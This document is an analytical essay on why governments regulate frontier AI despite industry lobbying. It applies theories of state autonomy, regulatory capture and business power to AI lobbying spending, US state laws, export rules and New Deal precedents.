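# What drives governments to regulate frontier AI despite industry lobbying

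## What does it mean for a government to act independently of industry?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so a law on frontier AI has to set a threshold, usually based on the computing power used to train a model. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models and choose their design, safety measures and release dates. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on the global governance of AI, Chesterman (2026) argues that this arrangement is the main obstacle to regulation, because private firms make the most important decisions and much of the economy has come to depend on their success, even though states still control markets and strategic inputs such as advanced chips.

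The firms also lobby heavily. Lobbying in the narrow sense means arguing a case directly to legislators and officials, usually through paid representatives. In the wider sense, it also includes election money, sponsored research and advertising. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

Governments have nonetheless adopted some rules. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California has had a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, and the United States has kept its restrictions on chip exports through a change of president and party. Several bills on frontier AI safety have supporters from both parties in Congress, but none had become law by late November 2026. Why do governments restrain the companies at some times and leave them alone at others? One explanation is that officials have their own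 goals and sometimes pursue them regardless of what the companies want, which political scientists call state autonomy.

### The state, its autonomy and its capacity

The "state" in this phrase is wider than the government of the day, which is the leaders who direct the state's organisations for a few years. In *Bringing the State Back In*, the sociologist Theda Skocpol (1985) uses the political scientist Alfred Stepan's definition of the state as "continuous administrative, legal, bureaucratic and coercive systems". These include ministries, courts, regulators, armies and intelligence services, which outlast elections.

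In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation whose coverage included the weights of certain advanced models (the numbers, set by training, that make up a model). The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. The permanent organisations of government were largely the same under both administrations, so they cannot by themselves explain the reversal.

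Skocpol defines state autonomy as the pursuit of goals "not simply reflective of the demands or interests of social groups". She was arguing against two views in which officials' own aims explain very little. American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s had mostly treated government as an arena where interest groups competed for benefits, and Marxist writers had mostly assumed that the state serves the economic system and its ruling class.

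The definition covers all social groups, including voters, so it requires more than independence from industry. A government that defies AI companies because angry voters insist on it has acted independently of the companies but not of the voters. Negoita (2018) makes a similar point in *The Always Embedded State* about states that ignore workers or peasants but are captured by business. He would call a state autonomous only if it can resist most of the influences on it, and he treats full autonomy and full capture as the two ends of a scale, with real states somewhere between them.

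Caughey and colleagues, in work on bureaucratic autonomy, break independence into parts that are easier to look for. Officials' preferences must be differentiated, meaning that officials form them independently and so could disagree with other actors. They must also be coherent, meaning that officials share one set of goals. If a commerce ministry wants to sell chips abroad and a defence ministry wants to stop the sales, the state has no single preference for companies to overcome, and a company that gets its way may only have backed the stronger ministry.

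State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its goals. It depends on money, legal powers and skilled staff, and it varies across policy fields within the same country. Distinguishing capacity from autonomy is useful because an agency can have one without the other, as the US Department of Agriculture did. Some writers instead treat capacity as part of autonomy, on the ground that a goal the state cannot act on hardly counts.

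Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold found that by the early 1930s the Department of Agriculture had experts, plans and administrative experience that most of the federal government lacked. Its officials used them to design New Deal farm policies that responded to an agrarian crisis without simply following the demands of powerful farm groups. Those policies then strengthened one lobby, the American Farm Bureau Federation, which became the dominant influence on federal farm policy after 1936. The department still had the capacity to run large programmes, but it had little autonomy. Some planners still had the autonomy to form their own aims, including plans that would have shifted economic or racial power in the countryside, but they lacked the capacity to carry them out, and commercial farming interests destroyed their efforts.

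A government can work closely with business and still act independently of it. Negoita discusses the sociologist Peter Evans's finding that the postwar South Korean state was closely tied to the country's industrialists but still fairly autonomous from them. He also discusses Imperial Germany, where the civil service drew many of its members from the landed aristocracy yet kept considerable autonomy from that class. Its officials shared an identity and were admitted by qualification. An AI regulator that talks to companies every week, or hires engineers from them, may be captured or just well informed, and we can't tell which from those contacts alone.

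### Recognising independence when it happens

Eric Nordlinger, a political scientist, sorted the possibilities in *On the Autonomy of the Democratic State* (1981). He compared what officials want with what the most powerful groups in society want, and arrived at three types of autonomous action:

- **Override.** The two sides want different things, and officials act on their own wishes anyway.
- **Persuasion.** The two sides want different things at first. Officials change the groups' minds, then act.
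- **Agreement.** The two sides already want the same thing, and officials do it.

Nordlinger numbered three types of government independence, which are called override, persuasion and agreement here for short. A legislature overrides companies when it passes a safety law despite their objections. Officials use persuasion when they brief executives on a security threat until the executives drop their opposition. Ministers act in agreement with executives when both expect growth from unregulated AI and the ministers leave it unregulated.

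Nordlinger counted a government as autonomous even when it agreed with industry, because he thought other scholars had been too quick to credit pressure groups for policies that both sides wanted. Officials may have wanted the policy for their own reasons, and might have adopted it even if the companies had stayed silent. That is a fair point, but the same record also fits a government that took its preferences from industry.

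Apparent agreement between government and industry can also hide industry's influence. *The Limits of the State* (Mitchell 1991), a critique of this school, cites Nordlinger's own later description of a vulnerable state as one that "dissuades itself" from acting because it expects to fail. For example, officials might want compulsory audits of AI models but quietly drop the idea because they think the companies would block it. The public record would then show no conflict, even though business power decided the outcome.

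Persuasion leaves more evidence, but the evidence is ambiguous. A company that once opposed government testing and now supports it may have been persuaded by officials. It may also have realised that it can afford the tests and its smaller rivals can't, or have won changes in the drafting that made the tests harmless to it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires dated evidence of who held which position and who changed theirs first.

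Override is the only one of the three that gives clear evidence of independence, because a theory that companies control policy predicts the opposite result. But "industry" is rarely a single bloc, and a rule that hurts one developer may suit a competitor or a firm in another trade. The evidence therefore has to show what particular companies wanted on a particular measure at the time. General statements in favour of "sensible regulation" are almost useless for this. The evidence also has to show that no other powerful group wanted the measure, because the AI companies may simply have lost to that group.

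Both Skocpol and Mitchell think Nordlinger made autonomy too easy to find. Skocpol objects that he defines it by officials' conscious preferences, so any official in any state can be autonomous at any time by deciding to be. She thinks the useful part of his book is the testable hypotheses one could draw from its typologies. Mitchell goes further, arguing that Nordlinger's theory makes officials autonomous by definition because it starts from their intentions, treats social pressure only as something they perceive, and then finds that they act on their intentions.

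Mitchell makes a related criticism of Stephen Krasner's study of American policy on foreign raw materials, which Skocpol had used as evidence. Krasner limited "the state" mainly to the presidency and the State Department, and left out the Pentagon, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA because they sometimes served narrower interests. Mitchell argues that leaving out the parts of a state that aren't independent makes the state look independent.

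Mitchell's objection limits how anyone can test the idea of autonomy on AI, but it does not refute the idea. The Commerce Department and the Pentagon are central to American AI policy, so a fair test has to count them both when they side with companies and when they don't. His deeper claim, that no clean line separates state from society, has some force where advisers move between AI companies and public office, because this makes officials' "own" preferences hard to identify. Even then, it is still possible to establish whether a company opposed a measure and lost.

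Independent government action is also not necessarily wise or restrained. Skocpol accepts that autonomous initiatives can be "stupid or misdirected", and she expects them to favour the authority of the officials who launch them. They also don't necessarily make AI safer. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed publicly with Anthropic, resisting a request from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's Claude model not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

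### Which measures bind

The tools governments have for dealing with AI companies differ in whom they bind and how easily the next leaders can undo them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The firms it covers, with penalties | The legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or a higher law overrides it |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; firms only where existing law gives an agency power over them | The same or a later president revokes it |
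| Export restriction | An agency, under powers from a statute | Anyone who exports the restricted goods or technology | The agency amends or withdraws it |
| Procurement decision | An agency acting as a buyer | Firms that accept the contract | The contract expires or the agency cancels it |
| Voluntary agreement | Officials and firms together | Nobody, in law | Any party walks away |

The names are American, but most of the instruments have counterparts elsewhere. The EU's AI Act is formally a "regulation" but works much like a statute.

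Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, surveyed American AI rules in late 2026 and found that most of the binding ones were state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower and covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. The federal measures Tam describes are mainly voluntary. They include a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement on safeguards between the administration and leading technology companies. The bills before Congress would go much further, with compulsory audits, pre-release evaluations and ways to shut down dangerous systems.

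A measure's legal force can differ from its practical effect. The AI Diffusion Rule was a binding regulation, but it did little once the new administration declined to enforce it. A company that depends on government contracts, meanwhile, may treat an official request as an order. The distinction between binding and voluntary measures is still a good place to start, because a company can refuse to sign a voluntary agreement simply because it dislikes it.

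Voluntary agreements are poor evidence that a government overrode industry. Unless officials threatened something worse, the companies that signed were either persuaded or already agreed. A binding statute does not prove override either, since companies may have asked for it or written the parts they cared about. How strictly a measure binds companies and how independently officials chose it are separate questions that need separate evidence.

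### Why timing is the hard test

Even if officials can override AI companies, that doesn't explain why they do it in one month and not another. The American constitution, the companies' wealth and the economy's dependence on AI investment change little from month to month, so none of them alone can explain why a rule arrives in January or disappears later in the year. This is as much a problem for theories of business power as for theories of state autonomy. If companies are strong enough to block regulation, a theory of business power has to explain why they failed to block the rules that passed.

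Skocpol argues that a state's autonomy "can come and go" as crises push officials to act and as the state's organisations change. The political scientist Hugh Heclo studied the history of pensions and unemployment insurance in Britain and Sweden, and concluded that civil servants had contributed more than parties or interest groups. Skocpol accepts much of this, but complains that he says too little about why particular initiatives came when they did.

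A crisis is the obvious candidate for what makes governments act independently of industry. Chesterman holds that major change in the institutions of global order requires one, and cites the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. His other examples complicate the claim, since governments moved quickly to protect the ozone layer but have struggled to act on climate change despite broad scientific agreement about the danger. AI policy has also moved without a catastrophe. The 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which led several governments to set up AI safety institutes, came after ChatGPT had drawn the attention of the public and politicians. Within two years the British and American institutes had new names, and the next summit in the series to draw wide notice, in 2025, was billed as a summit on AI "action".

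An explanation of when governments regulate has to identify a cause that changed before the decision and show how that change reached the people who decided. It also has to account for periods when governments did not act. If a shocking incident explains one new law, similar incidents that produced no law count against the explanation, unless some other necessary condition was missing. The relevant date is when the decision was made, which can be years before a law takes effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators hurriedly added provisions on generative AI during negotiations. ChatGPT can help explain those additions and perhaps the pace of the final talks, but it cannot explain why the Commission proposed the law.

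## How do AI companies influence policy?

Two theories from the 1970s give good reasons to expect AI companies to win most of their arguments with governments. The economist George Stigler explained how a small industry can organise and pay for the policies it wants, which political scientists call instrumental power. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why governments look after business even when nobody lobbies them, which is known as structural power. AI companies have both kinds of power, but there is much less evidence that either has decided a particular AI policy.

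### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

Stigler argues in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that firms seek regulation that benefits them. The state can use its coercive power to subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, all of which are worth money to the firms. Politicians can supply this regulation in return for the votes and campaign money they need.

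Consumers lose from this bargain, but Stigler argues that they don't stop it because each of them loses very little. A handful of firms share the gain, so each has a large stake, while millions of people share the cost. A voter who wanted to object would have to find out about the measure, work out its effects and persuade others to act, all to save a few dollars. Elections don't help much, because a voter picks a candidate on dozens of issues at once and can't vote on a single regulation.

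A small number of companies can also organise more easily than a large one. The economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group have a reason to leave the work to others, because they benefit from the result whether or not they help. In a group of five companies, each can see whether the other four are doing their share, and one company's stake may be large enough to justify acting alone.

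Stigler was mainly interested in industries that wanted regulation, such as licensed occupations that used it to keep out newcomers. AI companies more often want to avoid regulation, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a testing rule would cost five developers $100 million each and reduce the risk of accidents by an amount worth $10 to each of 100 million households. The rule would cost $500 million in total and bring $1 billion in benefits. Each developer would still have good financial reason to pay lobbyists to stop it, while hardly any household would spend an evening defending it. Safety rules are also harder to defend because nobody can identify the accidents they prevented.

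Under the theory, an industry can lose when it faces another organised interest. In one test, Stigler examined the limits that American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s. Farmers who used trucks wanted loose limits, while railways that competed with trucks wanted tight ones. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks threatened railways less. Many organised interests now have a stake in AI.

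### Influence without asking

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom pointed out that private managers in a market economy decide what to produce, where to build and how many people to employ. Everyone depends on these decisions. A government can forbid some things and offer inducements, such as low taxes, cheap energy or light rules, but it can't order managers to invest. Ministers may lose their jobs in a recession, so they need managers to invest. Ministers therefore think about how business will react before they propose anything, and managers get much of what they want without making a threat.

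In a 1982 essay, Lindblom compared the market to a prison because the punishment for upsetting business is automatic. When firms expect lower profits, they invest less and unemployment rises, even if no executive intends to punish anyone.

Governments that hope AI will produce economic growth are in this position. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) observes that many policymakers see AI as central to their countries' investment and growth plans, and that governments depend on the companies' infrastructure for their own work. It cites German authorities who discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies. It also cites research on companies that withheld digital services from places whose rules they disliked. This goes beyond Lindblom's automatic punishment because the companies acted deliberately.

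When an AI company threatens to withhold products or investment, its power over policy depends on how credible the threat is. A developer can delay a model's release in Europe at fairly low cost, but it can't move a data centre it has already built. Threatening to withhold investment also works only if officials want the investment, and they may want it less if local voters object to the data centres.

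Companies' influence leaves little public record when officials drop plans for audits before anyone objects. Minutes or early drafts could reveal it, but they often stay confidential for years. Researchers have therefore focused on what companies do openly, starting with their spending.

### What companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the American federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to a Financial Times count of these filings cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled in a year and Anthropic's had nearly tripled. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy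 fights* (2026).

Both companies still spend much less on lobbying than the older technology firms. Between April and June, Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 per Day*. Alphabet was paying 111 lobbyists. Meta again spent the most among the large technology firms in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

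The watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent 23% more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and 61% more than a year earlier. POGO gives a combined total of about $7.5 million, but the three filings add up to $5.79 million in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a tax code definition and the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare but don't obviously explain the extra $1.7 million, so POGO's growth rates are best treated as approximate.

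Many more organisations now lobby on AI. An OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus* counted 774 in 2025, and the number had tripled in 2023. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and nearly 170% more than three years earlier. That count includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and covers anyone who reported such work at least once in the year. Clients paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

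Technology companies spent €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, 55% more than in 2021, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. That figure covers the whole technology sector and every issue it lobbies on, so it can't be compared directly with the American figures for AI lobbying.

Public Citizen concludes that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Its counts can't establish that, because they don't distinguish lobbyists who want a stricter law from those who want none. The causation may also run the other way, since companies have most reason to lobby when they expect regulation. POGO links the record spending to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of new rules.

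The sums are also tiny compared with the money at stake. According to Infobae, Nvidia spent $640,000 on lobbying in 2024 and about $6 million in the first nine months of 2026, by which time investors valued the company at nearly $6 trillion, roughly a million times that nine-month spending. Either lobbying gets results for very little money, or much of the companies' influence has other sources.

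The filings leave out advertising, sponsored research and much of what chief executives do in person. Companies do not have to separately list executives' phone calls to the White House, such as those before the cancelled signing of May 2026.

### Tracing the channels

Researchers who study industry influence on policy usually call the result regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it covers instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on interviews with policy experts about how this might happen in AI. It identifies channels that include agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials take up), information management, and influence over academics and the media. It also describes cultural capture, which works through the companies' status.

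Interviews like these are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they record what informed people believe about influence. An expert who has watched a bill fail may blame lobbyists for a defeat that had other causes. The interviews also predate most of the growth in spending by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Birhane and colleagues drew up a longer list, with 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations
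- conflicts of interest, such as officials who own shares in AI companies or move between government and industry
- influence through markets, such as setting technical standards
- evasion of the law, including retaliation against whistleblowers
- influence over research and public debate

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had built up while discussing the subject, and 75 were Reuters stories sampled from periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people coded each article separately and settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. The two most common categories were evasion of the law and influence over research and debate, and the most common argument against rules was that regulation stifles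 innovation.

These totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The totals also depend on the coders' judgement. Before discussing their choices, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They then agreed on a set of labels, but another team might have agreed on different ones.

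Birhane and colleagues state that their results don't show whether any of the mechanisms changed a regulation. They would count a company that lobbied hard and lost the same as one that won. One of their sample periods covers the last negotiations on the AI Act, which passed despite companies' lobbying.

Birhane and colleagues count a government that repeats industry's arguments as captured, whereas Nordlinger would have called it autonomous if its officials believed those arguments. Neither classification uses evidence about where the officials got their views. Birhane and colleagues' coders also recorded economic pressure on governments only where a company made an explicit threat, which excludes most of the power that Lindblom described.

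American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before finalizing it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments that federal agencies received on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had marked by hand.

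Companies cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as companies, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited more legal and government material than companies did, and Tran and colleagues suggest that the two may divide the work. Companies weren't unusually likely to cite themselves. More than half of self-citations came from 38 organisations, which included universities and civil society groups as well as firms.

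This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with citations. It is weaker evidence about whether companies have an information advantage, because a developer can describe its unreleased models without citing anything, and nobody else can check the description. Tran and colleagues also could not test whether the comments influenced policy, since many of the requests for comment had not led to a regulation. Comments are also the most public channel for influencing policy, so companies have good reason to raise sensitive matters elsewhere.

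Tran and colleagues review research on whether comments change other American regulations, and the findings are mixed. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. Later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies do respond to comments, and that businesses affect the final rules more than other groups.

Alexander Love (2026) analyzed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the times an agency cites a comment, the binding text doesn't change. Agencies often cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they do so to build a record they can defend in court. An agency may therefore cite a company's arguments extensively without adopting any of them.

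The studies of AI show that companies use many channels to influence policy, but not how often those channels work. Showing that a company changed a policy would require evidence of which positions officials held and when, and none of the studies has it.

### Why delay might favour companies

Companies' influence may also grow over time. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, describes regulation of a new technology as a race between policymakers and the rise of a new interest group.

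One argument is that officials don't know in advance which harms a technology will cause. They can study some of them in a laboratory, but most effects on society appear only once people use the technology widely, so officials can't learn about them without letting the industry grow. That growth also gives the industry political power, and by the time officials know which rule they need, companies may be strong enough to block it.

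Callander follows Olson in treating politics as a contest between organised groups. He thinks a group's strength depends on how many votes it can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has and where its voters live. By this standard, a developer with a huge market value but only a few thousand employees in one city is weaker than its wealth suggests. Data centres could help the industry by bringing jobs to more electoral districts, or hurt it by making the public less sympathetic.

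Companies that enter the market early can use their political power against competitors as well as regulators. If a new firm has a better technical approach, established companies can lobby for standards that favor their own approach. Callander expects new firms to copy the existing approach for protection, which would leave better technology untried.

His remedies try to stop economic success from becoming political power. Congress could give responsibility for AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, since industry might already have captured an existing one. If Congress decided early which agency was in charge, companies could not look for a friendlier regulator. Governments could also keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts with the most jobs and the most appealing public message.

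He also hopes that competition will divide the industry politically, so that rival companies tell policymakers what they know about the technology. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier work with the economist Hongyi Li, cited in the chapter, which found that more market competition makes it harder to get companies to reveal what they know about potential harms. No company gains by exposing a danger that all their products share, even if rivals may be happy to expose each other's weaknesses.

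The chapter is a short essay that proposes a mechanism but has no data to test it. Its simplest prediction is that binding rules become less likely as the industry grows. Congress has behaved as predicted, but California, New York and Illinois passed their laws while lobbying was growing.

Callander says that politicians can ignore voters who don't know about an issue or won't change their vote over it, which implies that they can't ignore voters once enough of them care. An industry that grows quickly also becomes more visible, which can make it lose support faster than lobbying can win it back.

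### Companies that want different things

By late 2026 the industry had at least partly divided politically. The Business Times' *How Silicon Valley brought its AI fight to Washington* describes companies arguing in Congress, the White House and state capitals over how fast to develop AI and whether to release models openly. It concludes that lawmakers can no longer treat technology companies as a single lobby.

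AI companies disagree over preemption, meaning federal law or policy that blocks or overrides state law. Al Bayan reports that OpenAI tried to limit states' power to pass AI laws, while Anthropic mainly argued for stricter regulation. The dispute has reached elections, where figures linked to the two companies have backed rival spending networks, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026).

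AI companies disagree about open models because they sell different things. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can run and modify it. PYMNTS lists rules on publishing weights among the industry's main lobbying concerns in 2026. A developer can't recall published weights or watch how people use them, so a law that made developers prevent misuse after release would threaten its business. The same law would barely inconvenience a rival that runs its models on its own servers.

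Testing raises similar conflicts. OpenAI's filing for the third quarter of 2026 covered safety oversight frameworks and cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, according to Infobae. Smaller developers may be unable to afford testing, and companies can disagree about who should run the tests and whether a poor result should stop a release. The last question became more pressing after the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 because of cybersecurity concerns.

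Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. Developers and the businesses that use their models each have a reason to want the other to pay. Many of those businesses can afford to lobby too. According to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, software and services companies accounted for only 30% of AI lobbyists in 2025. The rest came from other industries, including health care, media, finance, manufacturing and defence.

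POGO reports that some AI companies favour more oversight, though their lobbyists may still work to narrow particular bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he said in the same article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

AI companies still agree on many policies. They want rules that let them build data centres, and many want government help. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning an industrial policy that supports AI companies. OpenAI has also lobbied for antitrust protections that would let competitors share information. These protections could help companies warn each other about dangerous models, but closer contact might also make it easier for them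 to agree on what to ask of governments.

These divisions weaken the kind of power Stigler described, because companies that lobby against each other partly cancel out each other's influence. They also give officials more choice, since some company will support almost any moderate proposal. They do less to weaken the kind of power Lindblom described, because a government that fears losing AI investment will fear it whether or not the companies agree about testing.

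## When do state officials act on their own?

Stigler's and Lindblom's theories explain companies' victories better than their defeats. Skocpol's essay is mainly about times when officials pursue their own aims.

Officials might want something different from the powerful groups around them for several reasons. Their state competes with others, so they worry about its military strength and standing abroad, and they pick up ideas from foreign governments. They also have to keep order at home, which can push them into reforms that nobody powerful has requested. Some spend their whole careers in one organisation, where they develop a shared outlook and the means to act on it. Skocpol takes much of this from the German scholars Max Weber and Otto Hintze. In *Theda Skocpol in Conversation with Edwin Amenta* (Amenta and Skocpol 2025), she describes her research as a whole as "a Weberian program".

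She thinks autonomy comes and goes for two reasons. A crisis can prompt officials to use powers and plans they already had but would otherwise have left unused. The state's organisations also change, as agencies gain or lose staff and powers, or as their officials grow closer to an industry or to the legislature. A crisis can therefore explain when officials act, but what they can do depends partly on how the state is organised. If an AI disaster struck a country whose government employed nobody who understood the technology, its officials might be desperate to act and still adopt whatever the companies proposed.

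Skocpol does not say how severe the crisis or how strong the agency has to be. She hoped historical studies would produce limited generalisations and was not trying to write a general theory of the state, so most of her argument rests on her cases.

### Soldiers and civil servants

Her most extreme cases come from *Revolution from Above*, by the sociologist Ellen Kay Trimberger, which covers Japan's Meiji Restoration, Atatürk's revolution in Turkey, Nasser's in Egypt and the 1968 coup in Peru. In each of them, military and civilian officials took over the state, destroyed a landed upper class or aristocracy and redirected the economy. Trimberger calls a bureaucracy relatively autonomous if its senior officials meet two conditions:

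- They do not come from the dominant landed, commercial or industrial classes.
- They do not form close personal and economic ties with those classes after taking office.

In Trimberger's account, how far officials go in a crisis depends on their ties to the dominant class. Officials who kept these ties still introduced reforms, as in Prussia between 1806 and 1814 and Russia in the 1860s, but only officials without them took the dominant class's property.

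Alfred Stepan found that the officers behind the Peruvian coup and the Brazilian coup of 1964 had attended military schools that taught economic planning as well as counterinsurgency. But Peru's new rulers expropriated large estates, while Brazil's were more repressive and left the dominant class in place. Trimberger attributes the difference to the Brazilian military's ties to Brazilian and multinational capitalists. Stepan's finding that Brazilian officers had trained alongside industrialists and bankers supports her explanation.

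Trimberger's four cases are all successful revolutions, so they don't show how often insulated officials did nothing. A democratic government is also unlikely to treat AI companies as Peru treated its landlords. Her conditions are still useful because researchers can check where officials worked before, which shares they own and where they work after leaving government.

The conditions are also hard to meet in AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. A government that refuses to hire those people stays insulated from the industry but gives up expertise. Skocpol thinks a state does best when talented graduates regularly enter government careers with enough status to keep the most ambitious of them. Few governments can offer such a career to someone an AI company also wants to hire.

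Heclo wrote that governments "puzzle" as well as "power". Officials have to work out what a problem is and what might solve it, as well as settle whose wishes prevail. In Britain and Sweden, parties and interest groups made demands about pensions and unemployment insurance only occasionally, when crises prompted them. Civil servants kept working on these policies in between, mostly to correct what they saw as the failings of earlier policies. They contributed more in Sweden, which had a centralised bureaucracy before it industrialised or became fully democratic.

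This evidence doesn't fit neatly with a theory about crises. Skocpol accounts for it by saying that officials may also develop existing policies fairly continuously over long periods. On that view, only new policies tend to need a crisis. Officials could tighten an export rule without any disaster, for example, because companies have found a way round it. The distinction is reasonable, but it lets the theory fit a measure whether or not a crisis came first. When applying the theory to AI, it would help to classify each measure as new or a revision before looking for a crisis.

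### Independence in a weak state

The United States is a harder test for the theory than Sweden, so evidence that American officials act independently counts for more. The country never inherited a centralised bureaucracy, and it divides power between federal and state governments and among the president, Congress and the courts. Many agencies work closely with the congressional committees that oversee them. Skocpol adds that the country lacks authoritative planning agencies, public ownership of strategic industries and a prestigious civil service with reliable access to top posts.

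Krasner studied American policy on foreign raw materials for evidence that state officials act on their own, because diplomats' aims there often intersected with the interests of powerful corporations. He found that policy was most likely to depart from what corporations wanted when it involved military intervention abroad or broad ideas about America's role in the world. He argued that this was because the White House and the State Department are well insulated from particular interests.

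Skocpol accepts the pattern but finds Krasner's explanation incomplete. Krasner describes in detail how exposed different offices are to Congress, but not which features of an office insulate it. Without knowing those features, a researcher could easily call an office insulated because it defied companies, then say it defied them because it was insulated.

Frontier AI also involves both security and corporate interests. If Krasner's pattern holds, officials should be more willing to overrule AI companies on foreign access to advanced chips than on consumer protection. This prediction is more specific than saying that governments will sometimes overrule companies, and it could easily prove wrong.

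### Two programmes from one depression

The strongest evidence in the essay comes from the New Deal. *State Capacity and Economic Intervention in the Early New Deal* (Skocpol and Finegold, 1982) compares two laws that President Roosevelt signed five weeks apart in 1933. The Agricultural Adjustment Act tried to raise farm prices by controlling production and paying farmers who cooperated. The National Industrial Recovery Act set up "codes of fair competition" to regulate production, wages and hours in each industry.

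If lobbying strength determined policy, industry should have gained more from the New Deal than farming. Industrialists had large firms, effective trade associations and national lobbies. From late 1931 they were largely united behind a plan to relax antitrust law so that firms in the same industry could coordinate prices and output. They got more or less the law they asked for, and had even more control over how the government carried it out.

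Farmers were less organised, and their national associations were still promoting rival plans in 1932. The main ideas in the farm programme didn't come from farmers or their lobbyists. Roosevelt's side had to coax the major farm organisations into accepting limits on production, and one of them, the Farmers' Union, never accepted them.

The farm programme nevertheless did much better than the industrial codes. The agency that ran the codes became unwieldy and full of conflict, and Congress did not replace them after the Supreme Court ruled against them in May 1935. Disputes over the codes' labour provisions helped lead to a law protecting independent unions, which industrialists had not wanted. The Court also struck down the first farm law, but Congress quickly passed another. Between 1933 and 1936 the farm programme helped raise farm prices relative to industrial prices, though economists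 doubted that either programme did much for national recovery.

Skocpol and Finegold attribute the difference to state capacity. The Department of Agriculture already had its own experts, while the government had to build an agency for industry almost from nothing. Both laws came out of the same depression and the same Congress, so the crisis alone can't explain why one worked better. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of state capacity, because industry and farming differed in many other ways, including the strength of their labour disputes.

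Capacity also explains what happened after the laws passed better than it explains why they passed. The evidence that officials acted on their own is narrower, and rests mainly on the origin of the farm programme's ideas. Even this evidence doesn't settle how the experts came to hold those ideas. Experts trained by a business-funded foundation could have drafted the programme before any lobbyist asked for it and still have reflected the views of business. The same question applies to AI advisers whose earlier research was paid for by AI companies or their investors.

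The way the programme was run also helped the Farm Bureau become dominant later. The government relied on local committees of farmers to run it, and the Farm Bureau expanded alongside them. Something similar could happen if a government asked a few AI companies or auditors to run its safety tests, since they would gain expertise and a reason to defend the arrangement.

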